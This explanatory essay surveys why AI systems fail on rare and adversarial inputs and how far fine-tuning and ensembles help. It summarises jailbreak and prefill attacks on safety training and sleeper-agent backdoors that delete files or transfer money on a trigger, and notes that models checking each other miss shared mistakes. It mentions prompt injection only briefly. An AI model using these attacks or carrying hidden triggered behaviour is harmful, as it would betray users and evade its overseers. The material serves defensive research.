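Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from others. A person's birthday is an example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that facts of this kind set a minimum error rate for a model that has learned to imitate its training text, even if the text contains no errors. With at least 99% probability,

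$$\mathrm{err}\ \geq\ s-\frac{2}{w}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

Here err is the model's error rate, and s is the share of the N training examples that state a fact found in no other example. The term w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 if all the questions are about birthdays. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, or how far the probabilities it gives to statements differ from how often such statements occur.

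If 20% of the examples state a birthday that appears only once and N is 100 million, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model will make errors at least 18% of the time. The Good–Turing estimate implies that if 20% of the examples are one of a kind, about 20% of future cases will concern birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model gives unseen birthdays about that much probability, and nearly all of it goes to false statements because each unseen birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

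An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), argues that nobody could prove a much higher floor in general, because a simple memorising program can be calibrated and make errors at about this rate. More data can lower the floor only by reducing the share of facts that appear once. In a long tail, that share falls as slowly as the unseen share.

Being able to say "I don't know" doesn't remove the floor by itself, because the theorem already allows for that answer. A model can get below the floor only by being badly calibrated, which makes δ large but need not make the model worse. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed list and said "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood. They think models keep guessing partly because the usual tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for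 admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question, giving one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average by answering, so it does better to abstain.

Training a model to say when it is unsure seems a good remedy for rare facts, although it doesn't supply the missing facts. It also works only if the model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. The Go program KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed high through most of the games it lost to ring attacks, so a rule to resign or ask for help when in doubt would rarely have applied.

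### Rare events on the road

A self-driving car can't look up how to handle a strange scene, and stopping, its version of abstaining, may be dangerous in traffic. Developers therefore try to cover rare scenes in training. They search their recordings for moments when a car braked hard or a human driver took over, rebuild those scenes in a simulator, and vary the speed, position and timing of each road user. They can also invent scenes that no car has recorded. For any scene a developer thinks of, simulation avoids the slow return on collecting more data. Collecting 1,000 examples of a one-in-a-million scene on the road would mean recording about a billion scenes, but a simulator can produce 1,000 versions of it as easily as 1,000 versions of an ordinary junction.

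Anticipating a rare case doesn't always prevent the failure. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles with the US road-safety regulator because their software could let them drive past a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. Waymo had already updated the software in November to fix this, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing stopped buses after the update.

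Stopped school buses are common in American cities, and Waymo must have known that its cars would encounter them, so a shortage of recorded buses is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The reports from Austin suggest that the update had not fixed the problem for stopped school buses in general, even if it worked for the incidents Waymo already knew about.

### Cases that an opponent chooses

This arithmetic concerns cases that arise naturally. An adversary can choose all its cases from the share not seen in training, however small that share is. Large rings in danger of capture are rare in ordinary games of Go, but the ring adversary tried to create one in every game it played.

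Other attacks use inputs that ordinary data would never contain, however much of it was collected. For example, nobody writes a digit with the exact pattern of faint grey pixels that fools a particular network. Developers have to create such cases deliberately to cover them, as KataGo's developers did with their ring positions. Learning to resist altered inputs can also take many more examples than learning to classify unaltered ones.

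The best reply is that a model doesn't need to see every case if it can combine parts it already knows. Suppose traffic scenes contain 1,000 unusual elements, such as a loose horse or a broken signal. These form 499,500 possible pairs, and a model that has to see each pair will miss most of them, while one that understands the elements separately might need only a few examples of each element. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by suggesting that a model can use rare examples it has memorised to handle new combinations.

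*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) gives theoretical support for the idea that wider training data can cover rare cases. It describes artificial data built in L layers, where a fixed set of rules expands each symbol into several smaller ones. With v symbols and m equally common rules for each, a network can learn all the rules from about v × m^L examples. With 10 symbols, 10 rules for each and three layers, that is 10,000 examples. If every rule replaces one symbol with two, each starting symbol can produce 10 million different inputs, because building an input takes seven choices among 10 rules. The network can therefore handle far more inputs than it has seen. But the result assumes that the rules are equally common, and if some are very rare, a network may still miss them.

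There is less evidence from large models. Calderon and colleagues found some facts that a model couldn't supply when shown the original passage but could supply after reasoning. The model may have inferred these facts from others, but it may also have guessed correctly or stored them in a way the test missed. Such cases were fairly uncommon. Udandarao and colleagues found that a concept's frequency still predicted performance after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. That would be surprising if the models could easily build rare concepts out of common ones.

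An AI system can fail on a combination of features even when each feature is familiar, as the Go program KataGo did against ring attacks. These attacks involve only liberties, surrounded groups and races to capture, all of which appeared in millions of KataGo's training games. If David Wu's explanation is right, the network could count liberties along each stretch of the ring but not around the whole ring.

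## Does fine-tuning on discovered failures carry over to new ones?

Training on ring attacks taught KataGo to handle the rings in its training data but not new ones. A language model might generalise better, because its training data describes harm in many forms, which may help it recognise a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording. Developers usually respond to a failure in such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, selected dataset. This often prevents failures that resemble those in the dataset, but it works much less well on failures with a different cause. An attacker who can try many variations also regains much of the success rate that fine-tuning had removed.

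### What safety training changes

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the request and the answer so far. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the share fell to 2.1%, so a model can look safe even if training has changed only how its answers begin.

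Let x be a request, h a harmful answer, h₁ its first token and h_{>1} the rest. The probability π that the model gives this answer is

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.00009, low enough that most ordinary tests would miss it. But if the model produces the first token, by chance or under attack, the rest still follows nine times out of ten. This may partly explain why Angell and colleagues got harmful answers to so many requests when they tried each one 10,000 times.

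To test the idea, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions' predictions at each token of known harmful answers. The predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers also gave the safety-trained model the opening of a harmful answer and let it continue. Its continuations were harmful 42.1% of the time after a 5-token opening and 57.0% of the time after a 40-token opening.

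This failure occurs because safety training gives the model almost no practice at recovering after it has started a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. When the model instead learns from its own answers, nearly all of them already start with a refusal.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after k tokens and turns into a refusal r. They fine-tuned the model's parameters θ to solve

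$$\min_{\theta}\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\leq k})\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\right]$$

The first term rewards refusing after a bad start. In half the cases k is zero, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term rewards the model for keeping its original answers y′ to harmless requests x′. The weight α, set to 0.2, balances the two terms.

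After this repair, harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8% for openings of 5 tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% for openings of 40. The model also became more resistant to two kinds of attack that were absent from the fine-tuning data. On the same 330 requests, one's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and the other's from 54.9% to 11.3%. The repair presumably carried over because these attacks exploit the same weakness as the original attack, but both still sometimes succeeded.

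*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later described a staged order of training that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, including well past the opening tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful text becomes easier to detect from a model's internal activity as an answer goes on, provided researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. If so, the model can already detect the harm, and training has failed only to connect that ability to its behaviour. This is more hopeful than KataGo's case, where the network seemed to lack any correct way of judging rings.

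### Training against human attackers

Two years earlier, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research had tried to train a classifier that would almost never fail (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). They chose a task in which people can easily recognise a failure. A language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth, and the classifier is meant to reject the proposal if it describes a character being injured. The classifier fails when it accepts a sentence that describes an injury.

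The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples based on fan fiction. They then paid contractors to write descriptions of injuries that it would miss, and trained new versions on the examples the contractors found. The training data eventually included 1,492 examples written by hand, 12,514 automatic paraphrases, and 4,904 examples that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested wording changes.

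With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions, while examples that fooled the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of the remaining failures had therefore been there undiscovered from the start, rather than being created by training.

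Performance on ordinary text didn't measurably change. In a test on 100,033 new examples, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries.

The remaining failures seemed milder, with more implied injuries and fewer explicit ones, though this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they still found failures with direct injuries, partly because they searched differently from the contractors. A classifier could also improve on later attacks simply by becoming more likely to flag anything that reads like a contractor's rewrite, because about 62% of the tool-assisted training examples contained an injury, compared with 10% of the original ones.

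Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better but the situation to stay "qualitatively" the same. They had also tried and failed to train a language model to generate attacks. OpenAI and others have since succeeded, so there are now many more attacks to train on than in 2022.

### A planted failure

Fine-tuning on discovered failures can't directly address a failure that the search never triggers. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied an extreme case by planting a harmful behaviour in language models that appeared only when the input contained a particular trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that the behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

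If attackers find inputs that resemble the trigger for an unwanted behaviour and also set it off, training penalises the behaviour on those inputs. The model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the behaviour or by limiting it to the exact trigger, and nothing in the training data favours dropping it.

More recent experiments are more encouraging. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted behaviours in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Triggers included the name of a town and the language of the request. The defender, who knew neither the trigger nor the behaviour, planted a second behaviour with a known trigger and then trained that one away, hoping to remove the first as a side effect. Across 115 experiments, planting the second behaviour erased about 56% of the original ones. Training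 the second behaviour away removed most of the rest, with the original behaviour's success rate falling below 5% in 21 of 22 runs using one variant of this training and in 14 of 18 using the other.

So a planted behaviour can be easy to erase even when nobody knows its trigger. But these behaviours came from ordinary fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues cite others who have designed planted behaviours to survive several later rounds of fine-tuning. When the model contained up to four planted behaviours, the first step erased only about 36% of them. In one example the researchers examined closely, the model's internal activity still showed signs of recognising the trigger after the model had stopped acting on it.

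It is also unclear how far this applies to natural gaps. A planted behaviour is something extra the model has learned, and further training can disrupt it without targeting it. KataGo's weakness was a missing skill, and disrupting what the model had already learned would not supply it.

### Transfer to unfamiliar kinds of attack

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, measured transfer more directly in Laya, a small model that reads a text and picks one of several options, such as whether a customer's message is positive or negative. They sorted attacks on Laya into families, fine-tuned it on some families and kept the rest for testing. To isolate the effect of the attacks, they trained a control model on the same number of extra examples without any attacks.

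On attack families absent from training, the repair lowered the success rate from 33% to 3% for attacks that add sentences to the text, but only from 25% to 20% for attacks that alter individual characters, even though the training families included some such alterations. The added sentences all work through their meaning, so a model can probably learn one lesson that covers many wordings. Altered characters change how the model splits the text into tokens, and learning to handle one alteration may help little with the next.

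The 3% is an average over attacks, but an attacker doesn't have to choose one at random. Khan and P also let the attacker try 34 unfamiliar attacks on each text and keep the best. Against the repaired model, the average attack in this set succeeded 5% of the time, but at least one of the 34 succeeded on 58% of the texts. If successes were independent, that second figure would be 1 − 0.95^34, or about 83%. The lower result suggests that the remaining failures are concentrated in certain texts.

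The experiment used one model design and synthetic texts that another language model labelled. The researchers wrote only a few attacks per family, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

### Why published defences look better than they are

Most developers test a repair on a fixed set of attacks instead of adaptive ones. They may have trained the model on those same attacks or on very similar ones.

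*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) shows how much testing with old attacks can underestimate a model's failure rate. A search program developed attacks separately against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks developed against one generation and replayed on another produced harmful answers 1.4–7.9% of the time, while attacks developed against the tested model itself did so 12.3–33.7% of the time. For Gemma 4, replayed attacks succeeded at most 2.8% of the time, so a developer who used only those attacks would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of at least four.

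Rando and colleagues, writing in 2025, cite several reassessments of overrated defences and explain why overrating is harder to avoid for language models than for image classifiers. A program can search more or less automatically for a strong attack on any new image-classifier defence. But people were still finding better attacks on language models than programs were, so a thorough test took skilled labour.

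Automated judges are another source of error. If a defence blocks every answer that a model classifies as harmful, and the same model judges the test, the defence will get a perfect score even if the model misses half of the harmful answers. Judges can also count too many attacks as successful. The first version of the Gemma study counted every answer other than a refusal as a successful attack. By that measure, replayed attacks succeeded 14–52% of the time, but most of those answers were harmless.

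### Automated repair of ten known failures

The most ambitious recent test of transfer is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, complying with jailbreaks, inventing claims that a source does not support, and revealing private information. Five copies of Claude worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small open models with about 30 minutes of training each, and shared their results.

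Each failure had three to five tests, which the researchers chose to come from different sources. For each test b they measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{1-\mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, calculated by multiplying the shares and taking the root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so Claude couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easy tests.

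The researchers never showed Claude the test questions. They also had a further test for each failure that they didn't tell Claude about, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then ran Petri, an automated audit that simulates adversarial conversations, and the repaired models did better in almost every combination of failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on somewhat larger models.

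Anthropic reports that Claude's best method for deception closed 85% of the gap, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors Claude, because its figure is the best of many attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

When Claude had only one test to optimise, the resulting method did not generalise, which agrees with what Khan and P found. A repair carries over when training targets several different tests or sets of failures at once, so a developer who trains on a single set should expect to fix little else.

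Even the successful transfer is limited. The hidden test for deception is another test of deception, not of a failure nobody had considered. All the scores are averages, and neither the hidden test nor Petri uses an attacker trained to beat the particular repair. The revised paper has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which limits the claim to well-characterized failures. Chen and colleagues write that the automated researchers have no test to optimise when failures are rare or unknown. An earlier system from the same programme, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also starts from known failures.

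### What repeated repair costs

Repairs can make a system reject things it should accept, though adversarial training did not have this effect for Ziegler and colleagues. Their final classifier rejected 24.5% of harmless examples, compared with 25.5% for the original. The final classifier rejected so many because its threshold was very strict. It rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. Only 2.4% of the examples contained an injury, so it rejected about ten harmless ones for every injury it caught. A story generator can propose another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use.

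Later training can also undo an earlier repair. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the new data contained nothing harmful. A penalty for changing the first five tokens of its answers kept the rate at 3.2% and barely affected the summaries, but on mathematics problems the same penalty lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma's safety training hardly weakened in the same tests, so the damage varies between models. But *SafeGene* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for ordinary tasks often weakened safety across five families of models.

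A repair can raise the failure rate in one category while lowering the overall rate. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised the overall failure rate of WildGuard, a model that screens requests and answers for harm, from 9.2% to 17.1%. A repair then lowered the overall rate to 3.6%. But the repair also raised the failure rate for physical harm to 10%, from zero both before and after the fine-tuning. The paper attributes this increase to a shortage of physical-harm examples in the repair data.

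Fixing failures need not do much harm to a model's other abilities. Training Llama to recover from bad starts lowered its win rate against a reference model only from 51.8% to 49.5%. In *Active Attacks* (2025), several rounds of attack and safety fine-tuning left performance on general tasks about the same. Most of the running time went on training the attacker, and the fine-tuning added less than 6%. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and still found improvements for all ten failures. They acknowledge that skills they didn't test may have suffered. For three of the seven failures that human researchers worked on, none of the researchers' ideas improved the safety score without significantly reducing one of the other scores.

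### How far fine-tuning closes the gap

This evidence supports the claim that fine-tuning closes known failures, at least approximately. It sharply reduces the failures it targets, and careful developers can usually do this without much damage to the model's other behavior.

The evidence does not support calling the failure "closed for the class". The failure rate on unfamiliar wordings can fall a long way, as it did for Laya, but anyone who can try a few dozen attacks can easily trigger the failures that remain. Such an attacker is also weak compared with those in the Go experiments, which trained for hundreds or thousands of GPU days against a single victim.

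Whether fine-tuning closes gaps well enough to be useful is mostly unknown, because few researchers measure how long it takes to find a new failure afterward. Ziegler and colleagues measured this for their classifier and found that contractors using software tools needed about 26 minutes per failure.

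## Do several models together fail less often?

Developers can also combine several models into an ensemble without fine-tuning away their individual failures, hoping that when one model fails, the others will outvote it. This works well when the models fail on different inputs. But separately built models share many of their mistakes, and an opponent who knows how an ensemble works can look for an input that fools all its members at once.

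Suppose three models each fail on a share p of inputs, and the majority decides. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

If three models each fail independently on p = 1% of inputs, the majority fails on about 0.03%, or about 34 times less often than one model. If all three fail on the same inputs, the majority still fails on 1%. Even if only a tenth of each model's failures are on inputs where all three fail, and the rest are independent, the majority fails on the shared 0.1% plus about 0.02% where independent failures coincide. That is roughly four times the rate for fully independent models. Adding more models can remove the coincidental failures but not the shared ones.

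### Attacks that carry over between image classifiers

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) measured the overlap by attacking one ImageNet classifier and testing the altered photographs on others. Google's Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of unaltered photographs. A one-step attack designed against it raised its error rate to 69.6%. The same kind of attack designed against a different network, Inception v4, raised Inception v3's error rate to 43.8%, which is nearly half the increase caused by the direct attack. For a third network, Inception ResNet v2, the share was about 59%.

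Attacks that take many small steps are more effective against the network they target but carry over to other networks less often, perhaps because they exploit details specific to that network. So the classifiers share some weaknesses, but not all.

### The same wrong answers from language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on HELM, a set of tests from Stanford, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

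Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two models with nothing else in common might both choose the same one. Why they agree makes little difference to a majority vote, since the tempting answer wins either way. A bigger limitation is that this measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong.

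Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is how often two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. With four options per question, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on about 81.3% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3). If two models with that accuracy agree on 90% of questions, κ is about 0.46, compared with 0 for independent models.

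Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. The most accurate models are the obvious choice for an ensemble, and they make fewer mistakes in total, but a vote among them probably removes a smaller proportion of those mistakes.

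*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one comparison got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On some of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, though that would also happen if the answer key were wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors were independent and each model were right only 80% of the time, the majority would have been right on about 99.6%. But on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Giving more weight to the stronger models might work better than a simple majority, but it would still require some way to recognise when a single dissenting model is right.

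Developers also use one model to check another's answers, but shared mistakes weaken this too, because a checker that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, grade answers without an answer key. It marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have a key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

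### Why separately built models fail alike

Training data are one likely reason that different models fail on the same inputs. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts that are rare in one large collection of web text are usually rare in the others, so models from different companies have similar gaps. Another likely reason is the training objective. Training networks for average accuracy on the same images rewards them for using the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, so an attack on those features can fool more than one network.

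Similar designs also contribute to shared errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and coming from the same company with 6.6 points more. These differences are modest beside the average agreement of 42%, so choosing models from different companies with different designs would leave most of the agreement in place. Goel and colleagues also found signs that Mamba, whose design is quite unlike the transformer's, may not add enough variety.

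Some models may have an undisclosed common origin. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

This evidence doesn't show why different models give the same wrong answers. Companies rarely publish their training data, and nobody has retrained the same large models on separate data to see how much of the agreement disappears. Still, we would expect models from different companies and with different designs to share wrong answers if the training data and objective matter more than the network's design.

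### Defences made of several parts

Researchers have tried several times to build a robust image classifier by combining fragile components. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the defence.

One of them, feature squeezing, classifies the original image, a version with fewer colours, and a slightly blurred version. If the answers differ too much, the system rejects the image as an attack. Its inventors had reported 99.74% accuracy in telling attacks from ordinary images, but they used attacks that were not designed to evade it. Warren He and colleagues searched for altered images on which all three versions gave nearly the same wrong answer, and found one for every image they tried.

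They also combined three attack detectors that different teams had developed, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. They measured the size of an attack by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Fooling the undefended network took an average change of 0.11, while fooling it and all three detectors took 0.18, which is still too small for a person to notice.

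Shared weaknesses explain only part of this. Attacks designed against one of the detectors fooled the other two only 18% and 21% of the time, so their weaknesses only partly overlapped. But He et al. combined the network and the detectors into one formula and searched for a change to the input that would fool them all at once. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) similarly reports that ensembles that classify several transformed versions of an image gave less protection than expected against adaptive attacks.

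Tramèr and colleagues used several models during training instead. In ordinary adversarial training with a one-step attack, a network can learn to weaken the attacks designed against it without becoming robust. They prevented this by also training the network on attacks designed against other, fixed networks, which it could not influence. The ensemble only supplies attacks for training, and a single network makes the final predictions.

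The method reduced errors against opponents who couldn't see inside the network. Tramèr and colleagues tried 20 attacks designed against networks that had played no part in the training. The highest error rate was 44.4% for the undefended Inception ResNet v2, 34.5% after ordinary adversarial training, and 27.0% after the new method. Using a greater variety of outside networks in training seemed to matter little, since going from two to three reduced Inception v3's highest error rate only from 34.0% to 33.4%. Against an opponent who could read the network's weights, the new method was hardly better than ordinary adversarial training, which left Inception v3 with error rates of around 60%.

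A 2017 competition showed that such defences can do well on average but badly against particular attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' network won the first round, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The overall winner classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under the attack that worked best against it. The entry with the best worst-case result classified at least 53.6% correctly under every attack.

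### The multi-scale ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) attempted the most ambitious of these defences in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their network receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise and small shifts added. They also noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's earlier layers often still respond mostly as if to a dog. So they trained a separate classifier on each of several layers and combined the results.

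One badly fooled classifier can dominate an average of the ensemble's scores. Suppose nine members score "dog" 2 points above "car" and one scores "car" 30 points above "dog". "Car" wins the average because its 30-point lead outweighs the other nine members' combined 18. To prevent this, the ensemble's rule first adjusts the scores so that no member or class can dominate. It then takes the median or, for layers of one network, a score near the top, such as the third highest. An attacker therefore has to fool several members.

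Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, accuracy rose to 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best published defences. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that is not adapted to any particular defence.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) then trained the ensemble with the published code and attacked it with methods tailored to its design. The ensemble's random noise and combining rule made it hard to work out which changes to an image would help an attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a plain average and designed attack images against that simpler version, averaging over the noise. They then used those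 images on the real ensemble.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed under AutoAttack, no adversarial training | about 72% | about 48% |
| Re-evaluation, unaltered images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Re-evaluation, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Re-evaluation, adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The re-evaluation used only 100 images from each collection, but a fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be chance. The 11% is also well below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 in 2017 with adversarial training alone. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger, adversarially trained versions behind the highest claimed results because those versions were not public. Fort found a bug in their first report that allowed changes up to ten times too large, but the corrected attack still broke the defence.

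One kind of ensemble, randomized smoothing, has withstood attacks. It trains a model on noisy images, runs it on perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each new image, and combines the answers. A small change to the original image hardly alters the overall mix of noisy copies, so the method can guarantee, with high probability, that no change below a certain size will alter the result. Every member of the ensemble is the same model, so the guarantee comes from the noise rather than from differences between models. The method needs many runs per image, and its guarantee covers only small changes.

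### A varied team of chess players

The best evidence for ensembles comes from chess. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) turned AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, into a team of ten players. All ten share one network, which receives the player's number as an extra input. One player tries only to win. The others also earn a reward for placing their pieces differently from the most similar player on the team, until they are different enough. The team played no more training games in total than a single AlphaZero.

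For each puzzle, every player searches ahead from the position, proposes a move and estimates how well the game will go. A fixed rule then chooses the player with the lowest estimate among those close to the highest, as a precaution against overconfidence. The team solved about 9% more than the player that tries only to win, usually the strongest member, on 200 puzzles that enthusiasts had collected because they were hard for chess programs. The gain was about 2% on another set and close to zero on the remaining three. In further tests, a varied team also solved more than its best player did with the same number of separate attempts.

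A majority vote would have discarded any solution that only one player found. Choosing one player worked better because a player can test a chess move by searching ahead, and testing a move is often easier than finding it. When Zahavy and colleagues chose a player before the search, based on its initial evaluation of the position, the team did no better than its strongest member. Even with the search, the rule sometimes picked the wrong player, and the team would have solved more puzzles if it had always picked the right one. There was no comparable way to test answers to the questions on Colombian law, so when only a few models answered correctly, they were outvoted.

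In full games, the strongest member was 30 points better than AlphaZero on Elo, the usual rating scale in chess. Choosing a player for each opening by its results in other games from that opening raised the advantage to 50 points, which corresponds to scoring about 57%. Different players were good at different openings, so choosing by past results helped.

A varied team of models helped much less than training directly on a known weakness. A smaller version of AlphaZero solved only 3.6% of 53 positions designed to confuse chess programs. After playing practice games from these positions, without being shown the solutions, it solved 96%. When it practised on a random part of the set, it solved 88% of the rest, but after practising on one type of position, it solved only 12% of those of another type. A varied team is most useful for weaknesses that nobody has identified, because it doesn't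 need examples of them.

### Accidents and opponents

For rare cases that arise naturally, an ensemble is worth having if its models fail differently and there is some way to tell which one is right. Even without a way to tell, disagreement can serve as a warning. For example, the copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed far more often on unusual photographs than on ordinary ones. A system could pass the cases where its models disagree to a person. Disagreement would give no warning of failures that all the models share, which are more likely when a kind of input is missing from all the models' training data.

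Combining models can help much less against an opponent than against random failures. Suppose a change of length δ is enough to fool any one of n models, and the changes that fool different models are at right angles and do not interfere with each other. The opponent can add them, and the sum has length δ√n. Fooling ten models then takes a change only about 3.2 times as large as fooling one. If each model instead fails independently on 1% of ordinary inputs, the probability that all ten fail on the same one is 1 in 10^20. Real models don't fit this picture exactly, but it helps explain why He and colleagues so easily fooled detectors that differed a good deal.

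An ensemble is harder to attack when the opponent cannot inspect its members or test attacks on them, because attacks designed against other models only partly carry over. This protection weakens if the members leak or if the opponent can query the system often enough to learn how it responds. It also depends on the members having different weaknesses. Go programs apparently share a weakness to ring attacks, so a majority vote among them would probably misjudge rings too.

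## Methods aimed at failures nobody has found yet

Fine-tuning requires examples of a failure, and combining models helps only when they fail on different inputs, so neither method addresses a failure that all the models share and nobody has seen. For such failures, developers can train an attacker alongside the model, disturb the model's internal activity during training, train it with varied opponents or partners, or prove that its answer stays the same when the input changes by no more than a set amount. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has also tried to estimate how often a failure would occur without finding an example of it. Each approach answers part of the argument that rare-case failures are a fundamental limitation, but it protects a system only against what its search or proof covers, and an opponent may try something else.

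### An attacker that trains with its targets

GPT-Red, the attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the largest published attempt to combine automated search with training. OpenAI trained it mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of OpenAI's main models at the time.

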